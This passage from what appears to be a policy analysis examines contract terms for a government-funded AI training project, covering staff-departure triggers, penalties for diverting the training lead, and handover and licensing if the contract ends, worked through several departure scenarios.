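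8. If the contract ends, the lab hands over the project's models, code and training records. It licenses any older code that a successor needs to continue the work, and releases its staff from any promise that would stop them from joining that successor.

The lab would resist the eighth term most. US contracts usually give the government broad rights to data first produced under them, but the lab's older code is some of its most valuable property. The lab might accept a license that let a successor use the code only for the project and under strict secrecy.

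Under the sixth term, three people could leave every six months without setting off the trigger. That would be 18 departures in three years, more than the twelve people originally listed. The trigger should also apply once six of the original twelve have left, however long that takes.

### One resignation

Suppose the training lead gives two weeks' notice in the eighth month. The project learns of it within two days, the deputy takes over, and work continues. Nobody has to argue about whether the lab could have prevented the resignation.

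The project still loses the lead's judgment, and the deputy may have led only a smaller run. The rival that hired the lead may also try to hire the deputy. New training runs stop if the deputy leaves within three months, so the lab has a strong reason to offer the deputy more money as soon as the lead resigns, which is when the project most needs it to.

### One diversion

If the lab moves the lead to its commercial model without approval, it loses about $350,000 of its fee each month. Like a fixed charge, that loss won't stop a transfer worth $30 million to the lab. The transfer also counts toward the trigger, but this matters little if nobody else has left.

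The terms should also let an unapproved diversion of the training lead set off the trigger by itself, unless the lab reverses it within ten days. This is harsher than the treatment of a resignation because a lab can undo its own transfer but not someone else's decision to quit. The public technical staff would have to watch for a less obvious diversion, in which the lead attends the project's meetings but spends the rest of the week on the commercial model.

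### Eight people leave together

In the eighth month, eight of the twelve resign to found a company. The trigger applies at once, and the lab starts no new training run. If this halves the lab's costs, the 90-day pause costs the project about $49 million, plus $6 million in fee.

The lab's recovery plan would probably promote eight deputies. That could work if the deputies had practiced and stayed, but a group that leaves together may take some of them with it. The governments could instead end the contract and use the license in the eighth term to move the work to the second lab.

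The project could also try to follow the eight researchers to their new company. That company would have no large computers and perhaps no clearances, and US purchasing law generally requires competition, with exceptions for urgent needs and for work that only one supplier can do. The contract should not promise to follow departing researchers, because any group considering leaving would then have a first customer worth $400 million a year.

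A subcontract may be the best compromise. Google invested in Discovery Loop, its former employees' startup. The San Francisco lab could similarly pay the eight researchers' new company to finish part of the project, while the lab supplied the computers and code. The eight might accept if they left because they wanted shares in their own company. If they objected to working for the three governments, the project would have to rely on the deputies or the second lab.
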